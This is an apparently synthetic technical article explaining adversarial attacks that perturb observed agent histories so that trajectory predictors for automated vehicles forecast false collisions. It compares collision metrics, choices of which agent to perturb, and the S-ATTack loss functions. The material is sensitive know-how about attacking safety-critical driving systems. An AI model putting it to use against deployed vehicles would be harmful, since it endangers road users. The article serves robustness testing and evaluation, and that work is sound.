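# Adversarial attacks that make trajectory predictors forecast collisions

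## Trajectory predictors and what counts as a predicted collision

A trajectory predictor is a model that takes the recent positions of the people and vehicles in a scene and outputs their positions over the next few seconds. Automated cars and mobile robots need these forecasts because the people and vehicles around them are moving. For example, a car approaching a crosswalk has to estimate where a pedestrian will be in three seconds. In an automated vehicle's software, the predictor sits between perception, which detects and tracks other road users, and planning, which chooses the vehicle's path, so an inaccurate forecast can lead to a bad driving decision.

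Around 2021 researchers began to test these models with adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberately chosen changes to an input that make a model produce a wrong output. Here the input is the observed history of one agent (anyone or anything that moves in the scene), which is the list of past positions that the predictor receives. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) ran what they believed to be the first such test in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* Their opening example shifts a pedestrian's past positions by less than 5 cm, which changes the forecast from a clear path for everyone to two people walking into each other. Papers use the word "collision" for several different events, so how alarming such a result is depends on which event the word refers to.

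### What goes in and what comes out

In the notation of Saadatnejad and colleagues, Xⁱ is the observed history of agent i, a table with one x and one y coordinate for each past step. The predictor f takes the histories of all n agents and returns a forecast Ŷⁱ for each of them. *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual setting for pedestrians as 8 past steps in and 12 future steps out at 2.5 frames per second, or 3.2 seconds of history and 4.8 seconds of forecast. If a pedestrian has moved 0.5 m east at every step, the simplest predictor, which assumes constant velocity, puts them 6 m further east at the end of the forecast.

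Neural networks learn from recorded trajectories to predict subtler continuations. They now dominate the benchmarks, according to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025). Many also take maps, headings or speeds as input. Because one history can lead to different futures (the pedestrian may cross or wait), many predictors output several sampled futures. The number of samples, K, is usually 20 on pedestrian benchmarks. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), who attack a vehicle predictor, draw 100.

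### How a predictor handles interaction

People adjust their paths to one another, so a predictor needs to use each agent's history when forecasting the others. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020) compares about a dozen designs for the part of the model that does this, holding the rest fixed.

Pooling often starts from a grid around one pedestrian. Each cell records whether a neighbour occupies it, the neighbour's velocity relative to the pedestrian, or a learned summary of the neighbour's whole history. A small network compresses the grid into a single vector, which feeds into the pedestrian's forecast. If a neighbour is two metres ahead, the pedestrian should follow if both are walking the same way and step aside if they are walking toward each other, but a grid that records only occupancy looks identical in both cases at any one moment. Other models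 combine the neighbours directly without a grid, for instance by keeping the largest value of each feature (max-pooling). This works for any number of neighbours but makes it harder to tell them apart.

Attention gives each neighbour a weight and sums the weighted features. If neighbour A has a weight of 0.8 and neighbour B has 0.2, the forecast depends mostly on A. The model recomputes the weights as the scene changes. Graph networks treat agents as nodes, connect interacting pairs with edges and pass features along the edges. The difference is partly terminology, since Kothari and colleagues show that a graph network that weights its edges by attention fits the same general scheme as the other designs.

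Attackers can exploit these interaction modules. Changing one agent's history changes that agent's forecast and, through them, its neighbours' forecasts, which sometimes shift in a way that avoids the intended collision.

### Joint and marginal prediction

A joint predictor forecasts all agents as one consistent future, while a marginal predictor forecasts each agent separately. Marginal forecasts may therefore be inconsistent with each other, even if the predictor receives every agent's history as input.

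Weng and colleagues give the example of a car merging into a busy road. Either it pushes in and the other cars slow down, or it waits and they keep their speed. If each future has a probability of one half, a perfect marginal predictor assigns one half to "the car merges" and one half to "the car behind keeps its speed". But if the two forecasts are sampled independently, a quarter of the samples pair a merging car with a follower that does not slow down, and the predicted paths cross. The true probability of that pair is zero, even though each forecast is correct for the car it describes. A crossing between separately sampled marginal predictions is therefore weak evidence of a defective predictor, because the pairing alone can cause it.

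Schumann and colleagues write that most models predict agents independently, but Weng and colleagues write that most forecast all agents jointly and that the usual scoring then evaluates each agent's forecast separately. *Social NCE* (2020) describes two well-known predictors that fall in between, Social-STGCNN and Trajectron++, which forecast an agent step by step but use the neighbours' states only up to the last observed moment. The paper calls the resulting collision rates at long horizons "notoriously high", with no attacker involved, and scores these two models on the first four steps only.

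The scoring problem arises because benchmarks with K samples usually score each agent on the sample closest to the truth, which may be a different sample for each agent. *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (2024) reports that assembling a scene this way lowers distance errors but gives a poor collision rate. Weng and colleagues measured an average error of 0.233 m for the pedestrian predictor AgentFormer when each agent could use its own best sample, and 0.384 m when all agents had to share one.

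### What average error misses

The two standard distance errors are ADE, the average distance between predicted and true positions over all future steps, and FDE, the distance at the last step. If a forecast is off by 0.1 m, 0.2 m and 0.6 m at three successive steps, its ADE is 0.3 m and its FDE is 0.6 m.

Neither ADE nor FDE depends on where anyone else is. Suppose two people walk side by side, 0.6 m apart, and a predictor misplaces each of them sideways by 0.3 m at every step. ADE is 0.3 m whichever way the errors point, but the two forecasts stay 0.6 m apart if both errors point left and coincide if the errors point toward each other.

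Kothari and colleagues found the same gap in real models tested on recorded scenes with many interactions. Five variants had an identical ADE of 0.56 m, but their predicted paths collided in 5.4% to 9.0% of cases. Part of the reason is that the networks are trained to reduce displacement error and learn collision avoidance only indirectly. Collision rate alone would also be a poor measure. In the same comparison, Social Force and ORCA, two older models with hand-written avoidance rules, produced no collisions but had higher ADEs of 0.89 m and 0.68 m.

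### Adversarial perturbations, and why collisions became the test

Adversarial perturbations first drew attention in image classification, where a change too faint for a person to notice can change the predicted label. Saadatnejad and colleagues apply the idea to trajectory prediction by adding a table of offsets, R, to the past positions of one agent, called the perturbed agent. The other agents' histories stay the same. The perturbation bound ε is the largest offset allowed at any past position. They set it to 0.2 m because state-of-the-art methods for locating people have a larger average error than that.

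They find the offsets using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the offsets slightly in the direction that most reduces a chosen loss (roughly, the distance between two forecasts) and moves any offset outside the allowed range back to the edge of it. With a limit of 0.20 m, for example, if a step increases the eastward offset of one point from 0.19 m to 0.23 m, the algorithm resets it to 0.20 m. The paper defines ε as a limit on the length of each offset, but its algorithm limits the x and y parts separately, so a diagonal offset could reach 0.28 m.

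A white-box attack computes the direction of each step from the model's gradients, which describe how the output responds to each input coordinate. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. For example, it might try fifty small shifts to a pedestrian's past positions, keep the one that brings two forecasts closest together, and repeat from there.

An attack on a trajectory predictor needs a definition of failure. A classifier fails when an imperceptible change to its input alters the label, but a forecast has no label. Any shift in the history moves the forecast a little, as it should, because a person who started elsewhere will probably end up elsewhere. Saadatnejad and colleagues therefore needed an output that would be wrong under any small shift. They chose collisions because people rarely collide, and because earlier papers had cited collision-free forecasts as evidence that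 their models were "social".

The choice is a fair challenge to those papers, but it doesn't fully test whether a model understands interaction, because people also walk in groups and follow one another. A predicted collision is also not always a mistake. *SafeCritic* (2019) argues that a predictor should forecast collisions where they are likely. A model that never did so would be of little use to a vehicle that needs a warning.

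### Four events under one name

Papers use "collision" for different events, and a left-turn scenario used by Schumann and colleagues helps to distinguish them. The ego vehicle, the automated vehicle that runs the predictor, is driving straight through an intersection, and an oncoming car is about to turn left across its path.

Suppose the predictor forecasts both cars and the two predicted paths meet in the middle of the intersection. This is the sense Saadatnejad and colleagues use. In their definition the perturbed agent (agent 1) collides with a neighbour j if, at some future step t,

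‖Ŷₜʲ − Ŷₜ¹‖ < γ,

where γ is the collision threshold. Both paths are output of the model. The actual future does not enter.

An ego vehicle that already has a plan, however, does not need to forecast its own path. Schumann and colleagues compare the forecast for the turning car with the path the ego vehicle actually took. An attack that makes the two meet is a false-positive collision attack, because the predicted crash will not happen. Kothari and colleagues measured something similar for pedestrians, counting collisions between a predicted path and the neighbours' recorded paths as well as collisions between predicted paths. Compared with a model that ignores neighbours, their best interaction module cut collisions between predicted paths from 13.6% to 5.4%, but collisions with recorded paths only from 14.8% to 13.0%. A model can predict paths that avoid one another but differ from the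 ones people took.

A false negative occurs when the turning car is on course to hit the ego vehicle but the predictor forecasts that it will pass. This is the more dangerous error because nothing in the forecast prompts the ego vehicle to brake. Schumann and colleagues introduced the false-negative collision attack to produce it.

For the ego vehicle to actually crash, a planner has to act on the wrong forecast. A cautious planner may avoid a crash despite the error, while an overcautious one may brake hard in front of a following car that the collision count did not include. The result also depends on whether the ego vehicle follows one fixed plan (an open-loop test) or replans as the scene changes (a closed-loop test). Wang and colleagues warn that better prediction scores, measured in isolation, do not necessarily improve the whole system. Similarly, an attack that worsens those scores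 may not make the whole system perform worse.

### When do two paths touch?

Each of these events needs a rule for contact. For pedestrians, the usual rule is that two people collide when the distance between their centres falls below a threshold. Saadatnejad and colleagues set this threshold, γ, to 0.2 m, which is equivalent to treating each person as a circle of 10 cm radius. *SafeCritic* used 0.10 m. People are wider than either threshold, so both rules register only deep overlaps.

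A larger radius can produce false collisions. Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux (2023), in *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities*, tried radii of 0.1 m and 0.2 m. At 0.2 m, recorded pedestrians counted as colliding in four of the low-density datasets, although real collisions between pedestrians are very rare. When the researchers animated these paths, they found that some belonged to people walking close together in a group. They also object that a yes-or-no rule treats brushing shoulders the same as a head-on crash.

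For vehicles, Schumann and colleagues check whether rectangular outlines overlap, which can give the opposite result to a threshold γ on the distance between centres. Suppose two cars, each 1.7 m wide (the width they assume), pass in opposite directions on straight parallel paths whose centre lines are 1.5 m apart. Their outlines overlap by 0.2 m, so the cars scrape along each other's sides, but their centres never come closer than 1.5 m, so γ = 0.2 m detects no collision. Raising γ to 2 m catches this case but also flags two cars whose centres pass 1.9 m apart, which leaves a gap of 0.2 m between their sides. Because cars are much longer than they are wide, no single distance works for both side and rear-end contact, and even γ = 2 m misses the first contact in a rear-end collision between two cars 4.5 m long, whose centres are then 4.5 m apart.

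Checking for collisions only at the recorded time steps can miss those that happen in between. At 2.5 frames per second, two pedestrians walking straight at each other, each at 1.4 m per second, can be 0.56 m apart in one frame and 0.56 m apart in the next, having passed through each other between frames. Weng and colleagues instead check whether the line segments between successive positions come within 0.2 m of each other. This catches the pass-through, but it can also flag two people who cross the same spot at slightly different moments within one interval.

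### What the rate counts

Even when the contact rule is fixed, the same forecast can have different collision rates depending on the formula. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) gives an example with three pedestrians, two of whose predicted paths collide. It divides the number of colliding trajectories by the total number of trajectories, which gives 2/3. The formula that Korbmacher and colleagues use assigns a whole scene the value 1 if any pair in it touches, so the same forecast scores 1. The overlap rate in the survey by Wang and colleagues divides the number of colliding pairs by the number of agents, which gives 1/3.

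Attack papers also differ in what they count. Saadatnejad and colleagues count the test cases in which the perturbed agent's forecast touches any neighbour's forecast at any step. Schumann and colleagues measure the share of the 100 sampled predictions in which the outlines overlap at some step. If an attack made 2 of the 100 samples collide in every scene, its collision rate would be 2% by this second measure, but 100% under a rule that counted scenes with at least one colliding sample.

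### The rate before the attack

Predictors forecast collisions on untouched data too, and how often they do so varies with the model and with the rules above.

| Test | Contact rule | Rate is a share of | Rate with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saadatnejad and colleagues, six pedestrian predictors | centres closer than 0.2 m at a step | test cases | 7.3% to 16.3% |
| Weng and colleagues, AgentFormer | path segments within 0.2 m | agents, averaged over samples | 6.3% |
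| Schumann and colleagues, Trajectron++ | overlapping vehicle outlines | sampled predictions | 1.5% |

Under Weng and colleagues' rule, the recorded pedestrians in the same data collide at a rate of 0.5%. This is a better baseline than zero because it includes any real walking that the rule wrongly counts as a collision. The predictor's rate is 6.3% without any attack, and the difference between the two rates is due to the predictor itself.

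A collision rate under attack means little without the unattacked rate for comparison. In tests by Schumann and colleagues, false-positive attacks raised the sampled rate from 1.5% to about 2%, so the attacks accounted for only about a quarter of the final rate.

Cases that collide before the attack can also inflate the number of successes. Saadatnejad and colleagues use a search that starts with offsets of zero and stops at the first collision, so a case that already collides counts as a success before the attack has changed anything. Suppose 15% of cases collide before the attack and 60% collide after it, including all of the original 15%. Out of every 100 cases, the attack has then caused collisions in 45 of the 85 that were initially safe, or 53%. A tester can report that percentage directly, provided both runs use the same contact rule, counting method and forecast length.

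## Choosing which agent to perturb

Suppose a tester wants a predictor to forecast a collision between two pedestrians, A and B, who will pass each other safely. The tester can alter A's observed history, the histories of both A and B, or only the history of a third agent, C, if C's movements influence where the predictor places A and B. Saadatnejad and colleagues illustrate all three options in a single scene, and the predicted paths of A and B meet each time.

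Their collision rates, however, come only from attacks on A. They take each agent in a scene in turn as A and leave attacks on C, or on both agents, to future work, so the only evidence for those attacks is one picture each. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) is just as narrow. It alters only the target agent's past, evaluates that agent's forecast, and excludes models that predict all agents at once.

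### What each choice assumes about the adversary

To perturb one agent, an adversary must control either that road user or its track in the ego vehicle's data. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) studies the physical version, in which an attacker drives a car along a slightly altered path and the ego vehicle records that path as the car's history. The attacker knows the prediction model's parameters and every agent's past and future trajectory, but moves only one car. A model of vehicle motion keeps that car's path drivable.

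Perturbing both A and B requires two cooperating road users, or someone who can edit the tracking data. If B is the ego vehicle, the attacker has to falsify the car's record of its own motion. Perturbing both agents also doubles the total perturbation budget. With ε = 0.2 m, A and B can each shift 0.2 m toward the other, so a higher collision rate than for A alone may reflect only the extra movement. Repeating the two-agent attack at ε = 0.1 m would help test whether it does.

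Perturbing C also alters only one road user's track, but C has no part in the predicted collision. A defender who checked only A's and B's tracks would therefore find nothing wrong. The attack is less dependable, however, because it works only if C's track affects the predictor's forecasts for A and B strongly enough.

The perturbation may represent tracking error instead of an adversary's actions. The location errors that Saadatnejad and colleagues used to set ε affect every track in a scene at once, so under this interpretation, holding the neighbours' histories fixed is a convenience. A test of tracking error should let every history vary within ε, although a worst-case search over all of them is pessimistic, because real errors are not coordinated to produce a collision.

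### How a change in one history reaches another forecast

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, describe a structure that most interaction-aware predictors share. A history encoder turns the past of agent i into a set of features, Fⁱ. An interaction encoder takes the histories of i and another agent j and produces features Eⁱʲ for the edge between them. The model then combines the edges, for example by averaging them:

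Ēⁱ = Σⱼ wⁱʲ Eⁱʲ / Σⱼ wⁱʲ,

where wⁱʲ is 1 if the model counts j as a neighbour of i, and 0 otherwise. Finally, a decoder turns Fⁱ and Ēⁱ into the forecast for agent i.

An offset to A's history therefore affects A's forecast through both A's history features and A's edges. It affects B's forecast only through the edge between A and B. An offset to C's history leaves the history features of A and B unchanged, so it can affect their forecasts only through the edges that join C to each of them. Averaging weakens this effect further. If A has five neighbours, a change in the edge to C enters the average at a fifth of its size.

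If the model does not count C as a neighbour of A, the weight is 0 and small changes to C's history have no effect on A's forecast. A hard distance limit is an exception. If C is 0.1 m outside the radius, a shift of 0.2 m can bring it inside and switch the edge on, and the gradient does not show this jump. Perturbing C also has no effect on A's forecast if the edge exists but the decoder has learned to ignore it. Perturbing A still moves A's forecast toward B's, which does not change.

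Makansi and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much each input contributes to a predictor's accuracy, and concluded that well-known predictors ignored the neighbours of the agent they were forecasting. An input's Shapley value is calculated by adding it to every combination of the other inputs and averaging the change in error. Trajectron++ and another predictor, PECNet, relied only on the forecast agent's own past on three common benchmarks, including the urban driving dataset nuScenes. On a sports dataset with more interaction, the tested models did use information about the other players.

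A neighbour whose average contribution to accuracy is zero can still change the forecast, which is all an attacker needs. Suppose a forecast has an error of 1.0 m with no neighbours, 0.8 m with C alone, 1.1 m with another neighbour D alone, and 0.7 m with both. Adding D raises the error by 0.1 m when C is absent and lowers it by 0.1 m when C is present, so D's Shapley value is zero even though D changes the forecast in both cases.

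The 2021 result also looks dated. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) applied Shapley values to newer vehicle predictors and found that surrounding agents do influence the forecast, but inconsistently. A few agents improve it, more make it worse, and the two effects nearly cancel. Whether a particular neighbour helps or hurts also varies between training runs of the same architecture. An attack through C is therefore more plausible against these models than the 2021 result suggests, but the best C for one trained model may be a poor choice after retraining.

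### The frozen-neighbour experiment

The success of attacks on A would be unsurprising if the predictor ignored neighbours altogether. Saadatnejad and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation. Their attack normally reruns the predictor after every change to A's history, so the search accounts for changes in B's forecast. To test the explanation, they froze the neighbours' forecasts during the search, so the attack steered A's forecast toward a fixed path for B.

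The frozen attack failed on a case where the normal attack had succeeded. When the predictor ran on the altered history, the neighbours' forecasts changed and it predicted no collision. Saadatnejad and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have a limited social understanding, which lets them counteract some perturbations.

The logic is reasonable, because if the predictor ignored neighbours, B's forecast would not have changed and the frozen attack should have worked. But the paper shows the result for one case and gives no rate. The result also doesn't establish that the predictor moved B's forecast to avoid A's. The search stops when the distance is just below the 0.2 m threshold, so a shift of a few centimetres in almost any direction could undo the collision, and a model that responded erratically to A might pass the same test.

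Another of their illustrations, again using a single input, suggests that the response depends on the model. When they attacked five predictors on that input, the forecasts of Social-Attention and the directional pooling model D-Pool shifted to counteract the perturbation, while those of Social-LSTM did not change.

A tester could easily measure how much the neighbours' responses matter by running both the normal and frozen versions of the attack on every case and comparing their success rates. If the normal attack succeeds in 80 of 100 cases, 75 successes for the frozen one would mean the responses hardly matter, while 20 would mean they matter a great deal. The tester would also need to record whether B's forecast moved away from A's or merely changed, to distinguish avoidance from noise.

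### The perturbed agent's forecast and everyone else's

In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues perturbed one vehicle's history in nuScenes scenes and separately measured the effect on that vehicle's own forecast, which they call Motion, and the average effect on all the other agents' forecasts, which they call Interaction. They compared Trajectron++, which handles time and interaction in separate parts of the network, with AgentFormer, in which one agent's state at one time can directly affect another agent's state at a later time.

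The table also gives each model's reported errors without an attack, both with and without a map as input. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path is close enough to the true one, and the off-road rate is how often predictions leave the drivable area.

| Model | Forecasts measured | ADE | FDE | Miss rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | Perturbed agent (Motion) | 8.12 m | 12.35 m | 57.3% | 18.6% |
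| AgentFormer | Other agents (Interaction) | 2.03 m | 4.21 m | 30.3% | 5.1% |
| AgentFormer | No attack, with map / without | 1.83 / 2.20 m | 3.81 / 4.82 m | 28.2 / 35.0% | 4.7 / 7.3% |
| Trajectron++ | Perturbed agent (Motion) | 8.75 m | 13.27 m | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| Trajectron++ | Other agents (Interaction) | 1.98 m | 4.68 m | 43.0% | 8.71% |
| Trajectron++ | No attack, with map / without | 1.88 / 2.10 m | 4.10 / 5.00 m | 35.1 / 41.1% | 7.9 / 9.6% |

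In both models, the ADE for the perturbed agent is about four times the figure for the others. Cao and colleagues explain that the altered history affects the perturbed agent's future directly, but affects the others only through the interaction part of the model. The direct effect can be large. For example, suppose a predictor simply repeats an agent's last step and ignores its neighbours' histories. Moving the agent's last observed point 0.2 m forward and the point before it 0.2 m back lengthens that step by 0.4 m. After 12 predicted steps, the forecast is 5 m further on (12 × 0.4 m, plus the initial 0.2 m).

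The size of the Interaction effect depends on what the figures measure. Cao and colleagues describe both measures as changes in the forecasts, but the columns are standard measures of error against the true path. If the figures are errors, the attack barely worsened the other agents' forecasts, because seven of the eight Interaction figures lie between the unattacked results for the two versions of the same model, and only the miss rate of Trajectron++ is higher than both. If the ADE figures are instead distances between the forecasts before and after the attack, everyone else's forecast shifted by about 2 m, which is substantial, and C is a promising choice.

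I would not rule out attacks through C on these numbers in any case.

The attack maximised forecast error and did not steer any two forecasts towards each other. An average over all other agents can also hide a large effect on one agent, and an attacker needs to move only A or B.

Cao and colleagues also write that motion error was larger for AgentFormer than for Trajectron++, and suggest that AgentFormer's direct links between agents across time make it more vulnerable. But in their table, ADE, FDE and miss rate are higher for Trajectron++, and only the off-road rate is higher for AgentFormer. These results don't support the explanation, though it may still be right about some models.

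### How scenario generators choose an adversary

Researchers who test planners also have to choose which vehicles to manipulate. Their scenario generators make surrounding vehicles behave dangerously in simulation to see whether the ego vehicle crashes. Some generators, such as CAT, search the possible paths of an opponent vehicle. LLM-Attacker uses several language models to identify which vehicles to manipulate.

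In *KG-ASG*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) score each nearby vehicle for risk by combining its relevance to the ego vehicle, the uncertainty of its intentions, and the probability and consequences of a collision. They pass the highest-scoring vehicles to a 7-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on 1,500 examples. The model proposes a type of collision, such as a cut-in, and a role for each vehicle.

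The method then ranks vehicles by distance, risk and fit with the proposed collision, and selects one primary adversary, the only vehicle that may hit the ego vehicle. Up to two support vehicles may limit the ego vehicle's room to escape, for instance by blocking a lane or pressing from behind, but they may not touch it. The method favours support vehicles that are in the right place near the time of the main conflict and stay out of the primary adversary's path.

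These roles make it possible to tell which vehicle caused a crash. With up to three adversarial vehicles but no language model, the attack succeeded in 93.0% of scenes, and 43.6% of scenes contained several collisions. The full method succeeded in 92.6% of scenes, and no scene contained more than one collision. Much of this reduction in multiple collisions probably comes from the rule against support collisions, since the method rejects scenes that break it. A version with the language model and roles but without the strict rule succeeded in 92.8% of scenes, but only 68.8% were valid attacks by the primary adversary alone.

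KG-ASG changes future behaviour by keeping the first second of each scene as recorded and generating the next eight. If the adversary swerves into the ego vehicle, the collision happens in the simulation, so a predictor that forecast it would be correct. An attack on observed history instead makes the forecast wrong. This difference narrows in a long simulation because each generated second becomes part of the history that a predictor receives next.

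The two kinds of test may therefore need different agents. A scenario generator needs a vehicle that can reach the ego vehicle, while an attack on history needs an agent whose past strongly affects the forecasts, wherever it is. Support vehicles resemble C only loosely, because they act by occupying road space and C acts through the model's edges. Keeping agents' roles distinct is still worth copying, so a tester who perturbs C to make A and B collide should count a collision between A and some fourth agent separately.

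### A selection procedure

A scene with five pedestrians and a 12-step forecast has 120 possible collisions, because the pedestrians form 10 pairs and each pair could collide at any step. The number of possible attacks depends on whose history the tester alters.

| Altered history | Five agents, 12 steps | n agents, T steps |
|---|---|---|
| One of the colliding pair | 5 × 4 × 12 = 240 | n(n − 1)T |
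| Both of the colliding pair | 10 × 12 = 120 | n(n − 1)T / 2 |
| A third agent | 10 × 3 × 12 = 360 | n(n − 1)(n − 2)T / 2 |

That makes 720 combinations in a small scene. With 20 agents, the third-agent attacks alone number 41,040.

One search can cover many combinations, because the loss can determine the partner and the time step during the search. Perturbing one of the pair then takes five searches, each covering 4 partners × 12 steps = 48 combinations. Perturbing a third agent also takes five, each covering the 6 pairs that exclude that agent × 12 steps = 72. Perturbing both takes one search per pair, or 10. At Saadatnejad and colleagues' limit of 100 iterations per search, these 20 searches cover the whole scene in at most 2,000 iterations. However, a search that stops at its first collision leaves most of its combinations untried.

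For larger scenes, a tester could narrow the choice as follows:

1. Decide what the adversary controls. A hostile driver or pedestrian can be A or C. Tampered data can affect both A and B, and tracking error can affect everyone.
2. Run the predictor without an attack and set aside the pairs that already collide.
3. Remove each agent in turn and record how far the other forecasts move. Then restore it and apply several random offsets within ε. Removing an agent can reveal a link that small offsets are too weak to exploit.
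4. Perturb every agent in turn as A. This takes only one search per agent, so there is little reason to pick by hand.
5. For attacks through C, keep the pairs whose forecasts pass close to each other, and rank the possible third agents by how far their offsets moved either forecast. Attack through the highest-ranked agent and one chosen at random, as a check on the ranking.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 after retraining, since the influential agents may have changed.

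If three pairs in the five-person scene pass within 2 m of each other, keeping two of the possible third agents for each pair leaves 3 × 2 × 12 = 72 of the 360 third-agent combinations to test. The tester should report the other 288 as untested. For vehicles, road layout can help with the ranking. *Interpretable Interaction Modeling for Trajectory Prediction via Agent Selection and Physical Coefficient* (2024) found that agents in the target vehicle's future lane matter more to its forecast than other agents do.

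If no forecast moves in step 3, the predictor makes little use of neighbours in that scene, and attacks through C are unlikely to work. Random offsets can miss a direction that an optimised attack would find, though, so it is still worth running a few full searches before dropping C.

Perturbing A, perturbing both agents and perturbing C assume different adversaries, so each needs its own collision rate. Perturbing every agent in turn also gives crowded scenes more weight. If 18 of 20 attacks succeed in one scene and neither of 2 succeeds in another, 82% of attacks succeed, but 50% of scenes contain a successful attack.

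## Aiming at a neighbour and a moment: three loss functions compared

Once a tester has chosen A, the attack still needs a target, which is a neighbour for A to collide with and a future step at which the two forecasts should meet. Some targets need a much larger change to A's history than others. Saadatnejad and colleagues let the loss that the search minimises determine the target. They compare no-attention, hard-attention and soft-attention losses, and name the method S-ATTack, for "socially-attended attack". Attention here means the weights that the attack puts on possible targets, not the attention layers inside some predictors.

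### The table of distances

All three losses use the same table, D(R). After adding the offsets R to A's history and running the predictor, the attack measures the distance between A's forecast and the forecast of each neighbour j at each future step t:

dⱼₜ = ‖Ŷₜʲ − Ŷₜ¹‖.

The table has one row for each of the n − 1 neighbours and one column for each future step. The attack succeeds if any entry is below the collision threshold γ. For example, two neighbours and three future steps give a table with two rows and three columns.

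| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near neighbour | 0.6 m | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |
| Far neighbour | 4 m | 5 m | 6 m |

With γ = 0.2 m, the obvious target is the near neighbour at step 2, where the gap has to shrink by only 0.3 m.

### No attention

The simplest loss is the Frobenius norm of the table, which squares every entry, adds the squares and takes the square root:

‖D(R)‖_F = √(Σ dⱼₜ²).

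In the example, the near neighbour contributes 1.1 to the sum of squares and the far neighbour contributes 77, so the loss is √78.1, or 8.84.

The Frobenius norm in this loss gives the most weight to the longest distances, although Saadatnejad and colleagues describe the loss as a sum of distances that gives every agent the same attention. With a plain sum, shortening any distance by 1 cm would lower the loss by 1 cm. The norm's derivative with respect to one entry is that entry divided by the norm, which gives 0.5 / 8.84 = 0.057 for the 0.5 m entry and 6 / 8.84 = 0.68 for the 6 m entry. The derivative is therefore 12 times larger for the 6 m entry, where a collision is least likely.

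This can send the search in the wrong direction. If a change to A's history brings the far neighbour 0.1 m closer at every step but leaves the near neighbour 0.2 m further away, the loss falls from 8.84 to 8.72, so the search accepts the change even though it moves A away from the only realistic collision.

Even a search that minimised this loss perfectly could fail. For example, at a single future step, one neighbour might be 0.5 m to A's left and another 6 m to A's right, with neither forecast reacting to A. The sum of squared distances is then smallest halfway between them, where A is 3.25 m from both.

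### Hard attention

The hard-attention loss puts all the weight on the shortest distance:

Tr(WᵀD(R)) + λᵣ‖R‖_F.

W is a table of weights with the same shape as D, with 1 at the smallest entry of D and 0 everywhere else. The first term, written as a matrix trace, multiplies each distance by its weight and adds up the results, so it equals the smallest distance, 0.5 m in the example. The far neighbour no longer has any influence. The attack picks the smallest entry again at every iteration, so if step 1 falls to 0.40 m while step 2 falls only to 0.45 m, the next update aims at step 1.

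The second term penalises large perturbations, with λᵣ set to 0.1. If all nine past points move by the full 0.2 m, ‖R‖_F is 0.6 m and the penalty is 0.06 m, which is small compared with the 0.3 m gap the attack has to close. The penalty mainly removes offsets that achieve almost nothing, because increasing ‖R‖_F by 1 cm lowers the loss only if it brings the two forecasts more than 1 mm closer.

Hard attention's weakness is that it starts with the nearest target, which may not be the easiest. That neighbour's forecast may shift away as A's approaches, or the network may respond only weakly to changes that would close the gap. Suppose the 0.5 m gap shrinks by 1 m per metre of perturbation and the 0.7 m gap by 5 m. Reaching 0.2 m then takes 0.3 m of perturbation for the nearer target but only 0.1 m for the farther one.

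### Soft attention

Soft attention lets the search adjust the weights as well as the offsets. Its loss is

Tr(Wᵀ tanh(D(R))) + λᵣ‖R‖_F − λ_w‖W‖_F,

where the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. All weights start equal.

The function tanh is almost equal to its input near zero and flattens out just below 1 for large inputs. It turns 0.5 m into 0.46 and 0.7 m into 0.60, but 4 m and 6 m both become roughly 1. Bringing a distant neighbour slightly closer therefore hardly changes the loss. The table compares how sensitive each loss is to each distance in the example, ignoring the penalty on R.

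| Distance | No attention | Hard attention | Soft attention, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.057 | 1 | 0.131 |
| 0.6 m | 0.068 | 0 | 0.119 |
| 0.7 m | 0.079 | 0 | 0.106 |
| 4 m | 0.45 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 5 m | 0.57 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| 6 m | 0.68 | 0 | 0.000004 |

Under soft attention, the gradient through the 0.5 m entry is about 32,000 times that through the 6 m entry, even before the weights change.

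The last term, with λ_w set to 0.5, lowers the loss more when the weights are more concentrated. Six equal weights have a norm of 0.41 and lower the loss by 0.20, while a single weight of 1 has a norm of 1 and lowers it by 0.50. Saadatnejad and colleagues report that one target ends up with a weight close to 1 and the others close to 0.

That target need not be the nearest. Once one target has all the weight, shifting a little of it to a closer target lowers the loss only if their tanh values differ by more than λ_w. In the example, the values for 0.7 m and 0.5 m differ by 0.14, so weight on the 0.7 m entry stays there. Weight on the 4 m entry would move to the 0.5 m entry, because their values differ by 0.54. The early iterations largely determine which of the near targets ends up with the weight. They work to reduce all the near distances at once, and the distances that respond fastest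 shrink first and gain weight.

The tanh weakens the attack in sparse scenes. If every neighbour is at least 4 m away, the pull is at most about 0.001 and the penalty on R can easily outweigh it, so the attack barely starts. Hard attention keeps its full pull at any distance. The tanh is also scaled for distances in metres. In centimetres or pixels, even a close neighbour can produce a value near 1, so a tester would have to convert the coordinates first.

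### The search and its printed pseudocode

The paper's text describes projected gradient descent, but the pseudocode that Saadatnejad and colleagues print does not match it in two places.

The first is the direction of the update. The pseudocode adds the gradient of the loss to R, which would increase the loss and push the forecasts apart. Suppose that moving A's last observed point 1 cm east brings two forecasts 5 cm closer together. The gradient is −5, so with a step size α of 0.01 the printed update moves the point 5 cm west and widens a 0.5 m gap to 0.75 m. Subtracting the gradient moves the point 5 cm east and narrows the gap to 0.25 m. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the text describes the method as "gradient descent" and states each problem as a minimisation. The attack also could hardly have raised collision rates as much as it did if it pushed agents apart.

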